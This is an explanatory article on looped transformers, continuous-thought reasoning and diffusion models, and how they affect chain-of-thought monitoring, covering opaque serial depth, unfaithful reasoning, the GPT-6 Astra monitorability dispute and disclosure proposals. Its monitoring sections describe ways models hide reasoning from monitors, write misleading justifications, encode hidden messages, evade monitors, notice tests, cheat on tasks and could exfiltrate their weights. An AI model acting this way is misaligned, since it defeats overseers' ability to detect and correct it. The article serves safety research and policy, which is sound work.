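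To test what looping improves, they first had small networks memorise invented biographies. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops. They then had networks evaluate long arithmetic expressions without writing intermediate results. On the longest expressions, an ordinary 12-layer network got 34.8% right, and a 2-layer network looped six times got 78.0%. The looped network also ran 12 layers in total, but with far fewer weights. This supports the view that looping helps a model combine facts but not store them. The larger model's scores also fit this view, although real tests rarely separate the two abilities so cleanly.

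Looping also creates practical problems. Each pass produces its own keys and values, so four loops require four times the cache. When generating text, Ouro could keep only the last loop's entries with almost no loss, but it needed all four sets for the prompt. The early exits also did not work with the fast text-generation software that developers use for reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues tried two ways around this, and neither improved the model.

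### Looping on equal budgets

Whether looping is worthwhile depends on what the comparison holds equal. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the same number of parameters and the same training data, but let the looped model use more computation. At 1.3 billion parameters, the looped model beat an ordinary Transformer by 2.99 points on a collection of standard tests.

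They also found a cause of the unstable training. The network rescales its old state in every loop, and the effect compounds, as it does with DeepSeek's hyper-connections. To prevent this, they keep the scaling factor below one by computing it as the exponential of a negative number, as Mamba does to make its memory fade. The resulting model trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while the unmodified looped design did so only at the lowest.

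Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, held computation equal instead. All their networks ran 20 layers, but in the looped ones some of these were repeats, so they had fewer different weights. The looped networks predicted text worse at every budget, and the gap widened with more loops. The results fitted a formula for the effective number of parameters:

N_effective = N_once + r^0.46 · N_looped

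The exponent would be 1 if looping a layer were as good as adding new ones, and 0 if looping added nothing. At 0.46, a block looped four times is worth about 1.9 different blocks but takes as much computation as four. By this measure, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion.

The exponent depends on the architecture, and it rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues gave the network two parallel residual streams between loops, a form of hyper-connections. They found no consistent difference on reasoning tasks, so their results neither confirm nor refute the claim that looping helps reasoning in particular.

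Their method also leaves open whether the looped networks did worse because of the looping or because they had fewer weights. *SMELT* (2026), from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses this with a mixture of experts. In one comparison, the ordinary model has 12 layers, and the looped one runs the middle six twice, for a total of 18. To offset the extra layers, the looped model uses vectors of 1,056 numbers instead of 1,280. It makes up for the lost weights with 288 experts per layer instead of 192. The two models match to within about 4% in computation, number of weights and cache size.

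Under these conditions, looping reduced the training computation needed to reach the same prediction error by 6.8% to 18.0% in models with up to 54 billion parameters. The reduction grew with the amount of training computation. Looping helped most with code. The size of the reduction is uncertain. For the sparsest models at the largest amount of computation covered by the experiments, the estimate is 14.7%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 25%.

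An earlier paper, *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), got a different result when it compared four designs at equal computation. The ordinary mixture of experts came first, followed by a looped mixture of experts, an ordinary dense model and a looped dense model. But that experiment looped all the layers and did not match the number of parameters. *SMELT* matched the number of parameters and looped only the middle half of the layers, which in its own tests usually predicted text better than looping all of them.

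In *SMELT*, adding a third or fourth loop made predictions worse than with two, because the network had to be even narrower to stay within the same computation budget. Extra loops can hurt even when developers do not limit computation. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), a network of about 100 million parameters without stabilising techniques did worse with three loops than with one, even though it ran 18 layers instead of 6.

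*How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested up to 32 loops in models with up to a billion parameters. When the number of parameters was fixed but computation could grow, adding loops generally helped up to 16, with diminishing gains, while 32 loops made some small models worse or unstable. Looping all the layers worked best when parameters were limited, and looping only the middle layers worked better when computation was limited. Adjusting the weights slightly in each loop also improved results, most clearly with four or eight loops. However, a model with twice as many separate layers did better for similar computation.

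Loops also slow down text generation, because each loop must wait for the previous one to finish. Ekbote and colleagues improved a method that avoids this wait. It gives each loop the previous token's result from the loop before, so all the loops for a new token can run at once. However, the newest token passes through the layers only once before the network writes the next word, so any longer chain of steps has to run through earlier tokens. With some changes to how the network combines the two inputs, the method matched or beat ordinary looping in their tests.

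Looping is therefore most attractive when memory is the constraint, as on a phone. For a large mixture of experts, the best evidence so far supports a modest saving from repeating the middle layers once. A leading developer could have reason to use looping, but Raschka called the claims about a looped design in GPT-6 Astra rumours.

### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

A network can also do more work before it answers by keeping the steps of a chain of thought but leaving out the words. In an ordinary chain of thought, a model turns its final vector into a token and then takes that token's embedding as its next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe Coconut, a method that skips the token and feeds the final vector straight back in as the next input. They call each such vector a continuous thought.

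A vector can carry much more information than a token. GPT-2, which Hao and colleagues used in their main experiments, chooses among 50,257 tokens, so each choice conveys at most 15.6 bits. Its vectors have 768 entries, which at 16 bits each hold 12,288 bits, though most of that capacity may be useless for reasoning. When a written chain of thought could continue in several ways, the model has to commit to one. Hao and colleagues found that a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once, which lets the model search them in parallel.

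A looped Transformer repeats layers at the same position in the text, while Coconut adds a new position for every thought, with its own entry in the key-value cache that later thoughts can attend to. With GPT-2's 12 layers, six continuous thoughts take seven passes, or 84 layers in sequence, before the first word of the answer. The two methods can also work together. Geiping and colleagues started each token's loops from the previous token's final state, which saved one or two loops per token.

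A model needs training before it can use its own vectors as input. Hao and colleagues began with examples that contained written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts a few at a time. This makes training less parallel than it usually is for a Transformer, because the software has to compute each thought before the next. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an alternative, CODI, in which one model learns to reason both in text and in continuous thoughts. When it uses continuous thoughts, training pushes its internal state towards the one it has when it reasons in text.

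On a logic test that required planning through a network of links, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for a written chain of thought. Continuous thoughts seem to suit problems like this, with many branches to search. But on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a small model scored 34.1% with Coconut and 42.9% with a written chain of thought.

### Small networks that solve puzzles

The most surprising scores from repeated computation came from networks that are not language models. They were designed for puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

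In 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has only 27 million parameters. It combines a fast network that updates many times with a slow one that updates occasionally. They compared the two speeds to processes in the brain and reported a score of 40.3%, better than some much larger language models of the time.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, measured a score of 32% on its hidden puzzles, then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Replacing the two networks with an ordinary Transformer of similar size lowered the score on the public puzzles by only about five points. The system also has an outer loop that feeds its answer back in for refinement, and a single round of refinement added about 13 points. It also trains on altered copies of the example pairs from the puzzles it will face. When ARC Prize trained it on those puzzles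 alone, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from practising on the specific puzzles and refining the answers, and little came from the hierarchy.

The Tiny Recursive Model supports this conclusion. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung removed the hierarchy and used a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. The network keeps a draft answer and some working notes, both as vectors. It updates the notes several times, revises the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. She reported that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has about four times as many parameters. Both results show that repeated refinement can work well on a narrow task. Neither network can hold a conversation or attempt an unfamiliar kind of puzzle without further training.

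### BDH-CQ

Pathway's Dragon Hatchling (BDH), from 2025, is a language model loosely based on neurons whose connections strengthen with use. It uses a running memory instead of a growing cache, and Pathway reported that it matched GPT-2 at sizes up to a billion parameters. In August 2026 the company introduced BDH-CQ, a successor for puzzles that reasons by repeatedly updating an internal state without writing tokens.

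According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, BDH-CQ has 150 million parameters and scored almost 30% on ARC-AGI-1 with two attempts per puzzle. Pathway says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in its low setting, scored slightly higher at about 11 times the cost. These are the company's figures, though Lukasz Kaiser said in a statement that he had replicated the ARC-AGI-1 results. His replication makes the score more credible but doesn't confirm the cost comparison.

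The score is low by the standards of 2026. In July, ARC Prize measured 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the same test. The earlier Tiny Recursive Model also has a higher reported score than BDH-CQ, with a twentieth of the parameters, though the two may have been trained under different conditions. The case for BDH-CQ therefore depends on its cost and on whether the design improves with size. Pathway plans to scale it up to 600 billion parameters and build a full language model. For now, the puzzle score is little evidence of how well the design would handle language.

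Live Science also reports that extra loops increase neither the memory nor the computing power BDH-CQ uses. The memory claim is plausible, because each loop can overwrite the previous loop's state. But if every loop does the same work, 200 loops need ten times as much total computation as 20.

### Filling in text out of order

Text diffusion models generate words without having to go from left to right. To train one, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a text and have the network predict them from the rest. The model then writes in rounds, keeping only its most confident predictions in each round and redoing the others in the next.

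In 2025 LLaDA, the diffusion model that shares its architecture with Llama 3, scored 65.9% on MMLU with 8 billion parameters, while Llama 3 scored 65.4% at the same size. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion generated 1,479 tokens per second but scored only 40.4% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 56.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the company's smaller ordinary models. LLaDA2.1, released in February 2026, has 100 billion parameters and reached 892 tokens per second on a coding test. It can also replace words it has already filled in.

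A diffusion model's speed comes from taking fewer steps in sequence. An ordinary model with 32 layers that writes 2,000 tokens runs 64,000 layers one after another, while a diffusion model of the same depth that finishes in 64 rounds runs 2,048. The diffusion model does more work in parallel, which suits text whose parts depend little on one another. A long calculation where each line depends on the previous one should benefit less.

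Diffusion also weakens the link between the order of the text and the order of the computation. In an ordinary chain of thought for 17 × 24, the model writes 340 and 68 before 408, so the total can depend on the written parts. A diffusion model may settle on 408 first and fill in the working around it. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found signs of this in LLaDA and a similar model. On GSM8K, the models could decode up to 97% of problems correctly with half the usual rounds.

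Some diffusion models write in blocks from left to right, which restores the order between blocks but not within them. Developers can also save the partly filled text after each round to see when the answer appeared, though the model might not have written the reasons for it by then.

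## What hidden reasoning does to human monitoring

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often a second language model, that reads a model's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious so that the developer can block the action or investigate. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues for protecting this kind of oversight. Its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The paper points out that models that cheat on a task often state their intention first, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

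### Why hard tasks leave something to read

The argument rests on the fixed number of layers in a standard Transformer. Information can go from a late layer back to an early one only as a written token, so any chain of dependent steps too long for the layers has to go through text at some point.

Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand a model's written reasoning because models learn to write by imitating people. But a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code, or write down only the harmless parts of its reasoning.

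The argument also assumes that the most dangerous actions take a lot of reasoning. This is plausible for a model trying to copy its own weights to another computer unnoticed, which takes planning, but less so for a model that already controls something important and could do harm with a single bad decision. Korbak and colleagues leave this question open.

They also distinguish between a model that needs to write out its reasoning and one that merely tends to. Many models will write out the working for 17 × 24 even if they could give the answer at once. Reading the working is still useful, but a model could lose this habit without getting worse at arithmetic. If a calculation has far more dependent steps than the layers can handle, the model can't get the right answer without writing out its working. A harmless-looking chain of thought is good evidence that no harmful plan exists only in this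 second case, and even then the monitor has to understand what it reads.

The border between the two cases moves as models improve, because a model that can do more in a single pass needs written reasoning for fewer tasks.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), all at Google DeepMind, made the argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the longest run of computing steps, each depending on the last, that a model can perform without passing through readable text. The researchers count steps in a circuit of simple operations that take at most two numbers each, rather than layers, because people disagree about what a layer is. Multiplying a thousand pairs of numbers counts as one step, since all the multiplications can happen at once. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

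Their smallest example is a network with one input, two middle layers of four units each, and one output:

1. The first middle layer multiplies the input by its weights and sets negative results to zero, which takes two steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds them (two steps) and sets a negative result to zero (one step), which makes four.
3. The output multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes three steps.

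The total is 9. Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Finding that circuit is usually intractable, so researchers calculate upper limits on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the limit is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps. At the model's maximum text length, the limit is 11,662.

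Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, use slightly different rules and give an approximate formula for a standard Transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the number of tokens. For a text of 1,048,576 tokens, a model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers has a depth of 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. The table shows what happens if a developer changes how the model reasons.

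| How the model reasons | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| It writes 1,000 tokens | The count starts again at every token | 5,340 |
| It runs all its layers four times per token | 4 × 5,340 | 21,360 |
| It has 1,000 continuous thoughts and then answers | 1,000 × 5,340 | 5,340,000 |

Looping multiplies a model's depth by the number of loops, so the increase can be small or large. A model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers. Even the looped research model that runs 132 layers is only about twice as deep as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Continuous thoughts can add far more depth, because every thought adds to it and a model might have thousands of them.

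A looped model can also become very deep as a side effect of saving memory. Normally, each loop attends only to the cache entries that the same loop produced for earlier tokens. If all loops share one set of entries to save memory, the first loop for a new token can use results from the last loop for the previous token. Information then returns from the end of the network to the beginning without becoming text, and depth grows with the number of tokens. Sheffield and colleagues note that Geiping and colleagues proposed a version of this sharing. Ouro's option of keeping only the last loop's entries should have the same effect.

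Running memories such as Mamba and the delta rule make models only moderately deeper than Transformers, because they have equivalent parallel forms. A network that can only process tokens one after another gets deeper with every token. Depth has no fixed limit if a model stores internal vectors from one conversation and uses them in later ones, as some plans for continual learning might require.

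Among open-weight models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and the figure has risen slowly in recent years. By this measure, the largest Transformers are much closer to GPT-4 than to even a modest model that reasons in continuous thoughts.

### What the number leaves out

Depth limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, but how much it actually does also depends on training. A deep network may use its layers badly, and a shallower one may have learned efficient shortcuts.

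The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google, passes internal vectors as well as tokens from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if nobody can read those vectors, and 1.1 times if researchers can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would judge readability by evidence, such as whether people can use the vectors to answer questions about the model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues accept only text and other media, such as code and images, that the model learned to produce by imitating human-made examples. Developers can apply this stricter rule before they train a model, but a chain of thought still counts as readable under it even if later training turns the text into gibberish.

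The two groups' figures are not comparable either. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues' limits for the layers add up to 1,922, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues give 4,490. Comparing models under one set of rules therefore makes more sense, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting a model's depth as a multiple of that of a well-known model.

Their method also has a flaw, which they acknowledge. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of steps that run in a long sequence but involve very little computation. These probably include the 20 rounds of rescaling in its hyper-connections, where secret planning seems unlikely. Depth also misses some kinds of hidden communication. If two deep models switched from exchanging text to exchanging internal vectors, people could no longer read their messages, but the depth might barely change.

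### When the text is not the reasoning

Both definitions treat ordinary written reasoning as readable, but readable text can still misdescribe the model's computation. Researchers call such a chain of thought unfaithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this happens.

The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. Suppose a question about medicine includes the remark that a senior doctor favours answer B. The model answers B and gives three medical reasons, without mentioning the remark. Researchers can detect this by removing the remark and checking whether the answer changes.

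In other cases the model needs the extra tokens but not the words in them. It may use the additional passes through its layers for a calculation unrelated to what it writes. Researchers can help detect this by changing the text and checking whether performance falls. The third possibility is that the choice or order of words carries a hidden message, which researchers look for by paraphrasing the text. But a drop in performance after paraphrasing does not prove there was a message. Sheffield and colleagues cite a study in which rewording reduced accuracy partly because it removed hedging words.

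Unfaithful reasoning is not a product of new architectures. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues described chains of thought as incomplete, citing experiments that go back to 2023, when language models normally handled hard problems by writing out their reasoning. More recently, according to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's audits of its own models have regularly found some unfaithful reasoning, though the more powerful models do better.

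This evidence casts more doubt on whether models tend to write down their reasoning than on whether they need to. Korbak and colleagues point out that most tests of faithfulness use simple questions and do not separate the tendency from the need. A model that can answer a question without written reasoning can write inaccurate reasoning and still answer correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that models have struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor on tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought. So people have more reason to trust the written reasoning when the task is hard, as long as the architecture forces the model to write it down.

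### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The dispute about Astra began in the week of its release. The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in part of the model. According to Kahn, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and would share more about the architecture later. He had co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which named new architectures as a threat to such monitoring. He expected monitoring to get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Kahn also reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the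 reasoning legible, which seems to confirm that it used some. But Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* says OpenAI disputed The Information's reporting.

In response to the concerns, Pachocki also said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is the only technical detail that outsiders can use, and it is compatible with either modest looping or none.

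OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial fall in monitorability. In the main tests, Astra performs a task and a second model answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint in the prompt influenced Astra's answer. The second model sees only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. With only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on the predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning.

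Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, more often nearly empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence the monitor needed. When the two models wrote equally long chains of thought, the gap mostly closed, but not everywhere. In one set of health questions, information added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. But Astra's actions and final answers were easier to monitor than Sol's, partly because it more often mentioned in its answers what had influenced them.

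Other tests measured what the model could do without writing and how well it could follow instructions about what to write, such as alternating upper-case and lower-case letters.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without a chain of thought (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the chain of thought followed (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same ability in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

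The first row gives each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to solve the problems that the model solves half the time. UK AISI warned that its figure for Astra may be too high if similar problems were in the training data. The other two rows measure control over the chain of thought, which could help a model hide something but does not show that it tried to. Astra was also better than Sol at evading monitors when instructed to, though OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal reasoning that a task required it to write out.

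OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. This is reasonable, since a model that misbehaves less needs less monitoring. But less informative chains of thought would also make it harder to tell whether a model behaves well for the right reasons. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

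### Whether looping caused the fall

OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, because that control increased during reinforcement learning. An architecture normally stays the same throughout that stage, so training must have contributed, although a deeper network might also learn such control more easily. OpenAI gives no similar assurance about the growth in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

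Looping would most plausibly matter in that growth, and OpenAI attributes the lower monitorability partly to a reduced need to put reasoning into words. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's earlier leading models were about as deep as GPT-4 or slightly shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. This is an inference from Pachocki's remark, not a measurement.

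A two- or threefold increase in depth does not rule out looping as the explanation for a horizon more than eight times as long, because extra layers can help a lot on some tasks. In the construction for tracking cups, going from 32 layers to 61 raises the limit about 250-fold. The comparison is loose, because competition mathematics differs from tracking cups and training rarely finds such efficient solutions.

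There are also good reasons to doubt that looping was the main cause. A larger or better-trained model can do more in each pass without looping, and training can encourage short answers. Davies and Bearman note that other developers have reported similar trouble. Google DeepMind called monitoring Gemini 4 Argon more challenging than monitoring its past models, and Anthropic raised concerns about its Mythos models. If none of these models uses looping, Pachocki is right that monitorability can decline without it. But outsiders cannot check, because neither company publishes its layer designs.

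A developer could answer the question by training two models that are identical except that one has loops, then comparing how well they solve problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. As far as the two papers on the subject from November 2026 show, it had not yet given its promised description of Astra's architecture either. Davies and Bearman wrote that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the use of looping. Sheffield and colleagues, who had only press reports and Pachocki's remark about depth, called the cause of the fall unclear. On this evidence, training probably explains most of Astra's control over its chain of thought, while looping may have added to what it can do without writing out its reasoning.

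### The fear of a precedent

Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about what might follow. They argued that if a leading developer makes looping normal, competitors will copy it and go further, until models do all their reasoning where humans can't see it.

The technical basis for this fear is that looping has no natural stopping point. A model that can run its layers twice can run them four times with little change to its design. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling the depth would equal years of growth under the usual approach. A rule against any looping would be easy to state, but it would forbid a 60-layer model run twice and allow one with 120 separate layers, though their depth is about the same.

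Developers so far have limited reason to add many more loops. The best evidence at scale favours repeating the middle layers once, and Ouro got worse when it ran more loops than it was trained with. Designs that carry internal vectors from token to token are a greater concern. Sheffield and colleagues single out the full-bandwidth transformer, proposed in August 2026, which can pass such vectors throughout a text while writing ordinary words. A reader would still see a chain of thought, but the model could reason at length outside it.

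### What developers could disclose

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to do three things:

- Report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, with confirmation from an independent evaluator.
- Share their evidence on monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts examine the full results and run their own tests.
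- Publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning, including what evidence would persuade them that such an architecture is safe to use.

The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, as long as they match the best public models of six months earlier. Including prototypes matters because a company can drop a hard-to-monitor design more easily before it has built products on it. The evaluator might not need to see the architecture. Redwood Research suggests that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements could be enough.

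Davies and Bearman's work for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy covers more than architecture. They scored 21 possible disclosures for usefulness and practicality and chose five.

| Indicator | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|
| Access | Raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the text |
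| Faithfulness | Results from several tests, since no single test catches every failure |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone |

They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of this information but none had published all of it. Every indicator had appeared in at least one company's reports, so reporting all of them is feasible. But the companies use different tests, which makes their results hard to compare.

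Disclosure alone may not change much. Davies and Bearman hope that companies will protect monitorability if letting it decline damages their reputation, but they concede that OpenAI published Astra's results, was heavily criticized, and still released the model. Disclosure would still help competitors who want to preserve monitorability but worry that others are quietly giving it up.

### Limiting depth or limiting the loss

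A binding rule could restrict the architecture or the measured loss of monitorability. A developer can check compliance with a depth limit before spending money on training. The limit is also hard to game, because it depends on the design and not on how the model behaves in a test. But it would not have caught most of the known problems, because training can make a chain of thought shorter, stranger or less honest without changing the model's depth. If Pachocki's figure is right, a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra.

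A limit on measured monitorability addresses the real concern and leaves developers free to choose their designs. But the results arrive after training, when a company has already paid for the model and wants to release it. They also depend on the choice of tests, and a model with good control over its reasoning might behave differently when tested. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the system card does not give the limit.

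Redwood Research's proposal combines the two limits. A large increase in depth could trigger a review, and the AI company's published policy would state which test results it needs before going ahead. This seems better than either limit alone, because the depth figure gives an early warning and the tests show whether the warning was justified. Korbak and colleagues caution that a fixed promise to preserve chains of thought in their present form could rule out better safety methods, such as training that corrects the reasoning itself.

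### Monitoring internal states instead

If text becomes less reliable, overseers could look directly at the network's internal numbers, a method called activation monitoring. OpenAI lists it among the alternatives it is investigating. It would work whether or not the model writes anything. It could also lower a model's opaque serial depth, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, because vectors that people can reliably interpret would count as readable. Google's researchers have argued that they can often tell what the vectors in DiffusionGemma encode.

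Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods can fully replace written reasoning, and expect them to become less effective as models grow. They also think models that do long reasoning internally will be harder to interpret than today's, because such models may follow several lines of thought at once or use concepts that people do not have. Nobody has tested this on a leading model built to reason internally.

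The order of these changes therefore matters. While a model still has to write out its long reasoning, researchers can compare an internal monitor's findings with the text and see where the monitor goes wrong. If developers switch to continuous thoughts first, they will have to judge new monitors without that comparison.

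## Separating the model of the world from the goals

Even if people cannot read a model's reasoning, they may be able to control its goals. This is difficult with a language model because no separate part holds the goals. Developers train the same weights to predict text, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. To change the goals, a developer has to retrain the network and then test whether anything else changed.

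Several researchers want to build systems with distinct parts for predicting what will happen, judging how bad it would be, and choosing what to do. Developers could then replace the goal without changing the system's knowledge. Supporters also expect such a system to be more capable, because it could compare the likely results of several plans before trying any. A Transformer may do all this too, but people can't easily find the weights responsible and replace them.

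### Six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divided an agent into six modules.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perception | Turns sensor data into a representation of the current situation |
| World model | Predicts the representation that would follow a given action |
| Cost | Gives each situation a number, higher for worse situations |
| Actor | Proposes actions and adjusts them to lower the cost |
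| Short-term memory | Stores past, current and predicted situations with their costs |
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the task at hand |

The cost module has two parts. Designers write the intrinsic cost, and training cannot change it. For a robot, it might include terms for excessive force, extreme heat or a low battery, and LeCun also suggests social terms that reward praise from people and penalise their pain. The second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so that the system does not have to simulate everything far ahead. It trains on the memory by taking a past situation and predicting the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. The total cost of a situation s is:

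C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

IC stands for the fixed terms and TC for the critic's learned terms. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his design and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

### Predicting representations

Most research since then has gone into the world model. LeCun wants it to learn mainly by watching video, but no model can predict every pixel of a tree in the wind, and most of those pixels are irrelevant anyway. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary instead:

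1. An encoder turns the current observation into a vector.
2. An encoder also turns the next observation into a vector.
3. A predictor estimates the second vector from the first, often with the action taken in between as an extra input.
4. Training adjusts the encoders and the predictor to make the estimate more accurate.

The encoder can make prediction easier by leaving out the leaves, but leaving out everything would make it easier still. If it gives every image the vector (1, 1), the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing, which researchers call collapse. A network that predicts pixels or words can't make its task easier this way, because the data determine the correct answer.

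One remedy is to train the network to give mismatched pairs a high error. LeCun argues that the number of pairs required could grow exponentially with the length of the vectors. He prefers methods such as VICReg, which penalises a group of vectors if any entry varies too little or if different entries rise and fall together. The table applies these rules to four images, with a minimum standard deviation of 1.

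| Vectors for the four images | Standard deviation | Covariance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | Yes, the entries never vary |
| (−1, −1), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Yes, the second entry repeats the first |
| (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | No |

Some newer systems use a different penalty, SIGReg, which pushes the vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction. *JEPA-x* (2026) gives the training objective of one of them, LeWM:

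L = ‖g(Z, a) − z‖² + β · Ω

Here g is the predictor, Z holds the recent vectors, a is the action, z is the vector that actually came next, Ω is the SIGReg penalty, and β sets its weight.

Uncertainty is also a problem, because a single prediction may average the possible outcomes. If a car may turn left or right at a fork, the average puts it in the middle, where it will not go. LeCun adds an input that represents the unknown choice, so that each value of the input gives a different prediction. This input has to carry little information, or the predictor could copy the answer from it.

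According to HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots*, JEPA models have so far predicted an average. A preprint by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun partly fixes this without retraining the model for each disturbance. If a boat steers left and ends up two metres further downstream than the model predicted, the system estimates where steering right would have taken it by adding the same two metres to the prediction for steering right. This works over short steps because halving the step halves the effects of the steering and the current but quarters their interaction. The method corrects for a hidden influence only after the system has seen its effect, so it would not help at the fork.

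### One planning step

The system plans by searching for actions whose predicted results have a low cost. Suppose a cart at position 0 has two moves to reach a point four metres away. Its world model adds each move to the position, and its cost is the squared distance from the predicted final position to the goal.

The actor first proposes two moves of zero metres. The world model predicts that the cart will stay at 0, so the cost is 16. The gradient shows that lengthening either move would lower the cost at a rate of 8 per metre. With a step size of one eighth, the actor lengthens each move by one metre and proposes the new moves.

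| Round | Moves (metres) | Predicted position | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.75 and 1.75 | 3.5 | 0.25 |

The search approaches a plan of two moves of two metres each. The cart makes only the first move, observes its new position, and plans again, so an error in the world model does not spoil the whole trip. Engineers have long used this procedure, called model-predictive control, with models they wrote by hand. In LeCun's version, the system learns the world model and part of the cost function.

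Because this search is slow, LeCun also includes a fast mode, in which a separate network learns to imitate the results of planning and then chooses actions directly.

### Guardrails as terms of the cost

LeCun places safety guardrails among the fixed terms of the intrinsic cost. Suppose people may be standing beyond the three-metre line, so the designer adds a penalty of w times the squared distance by which the cart crosses it. The plan with the lowest total cost then stops at (4 + 3w) / (1 + w) metres, which is 3.5 metres for w = 1, 3.1 for w = 9 and 3.01 for w = 99. However large w is, the cart still goes slightly over the line, because a small enough crossing adds less to the total cost than getting closer to the goal removes.

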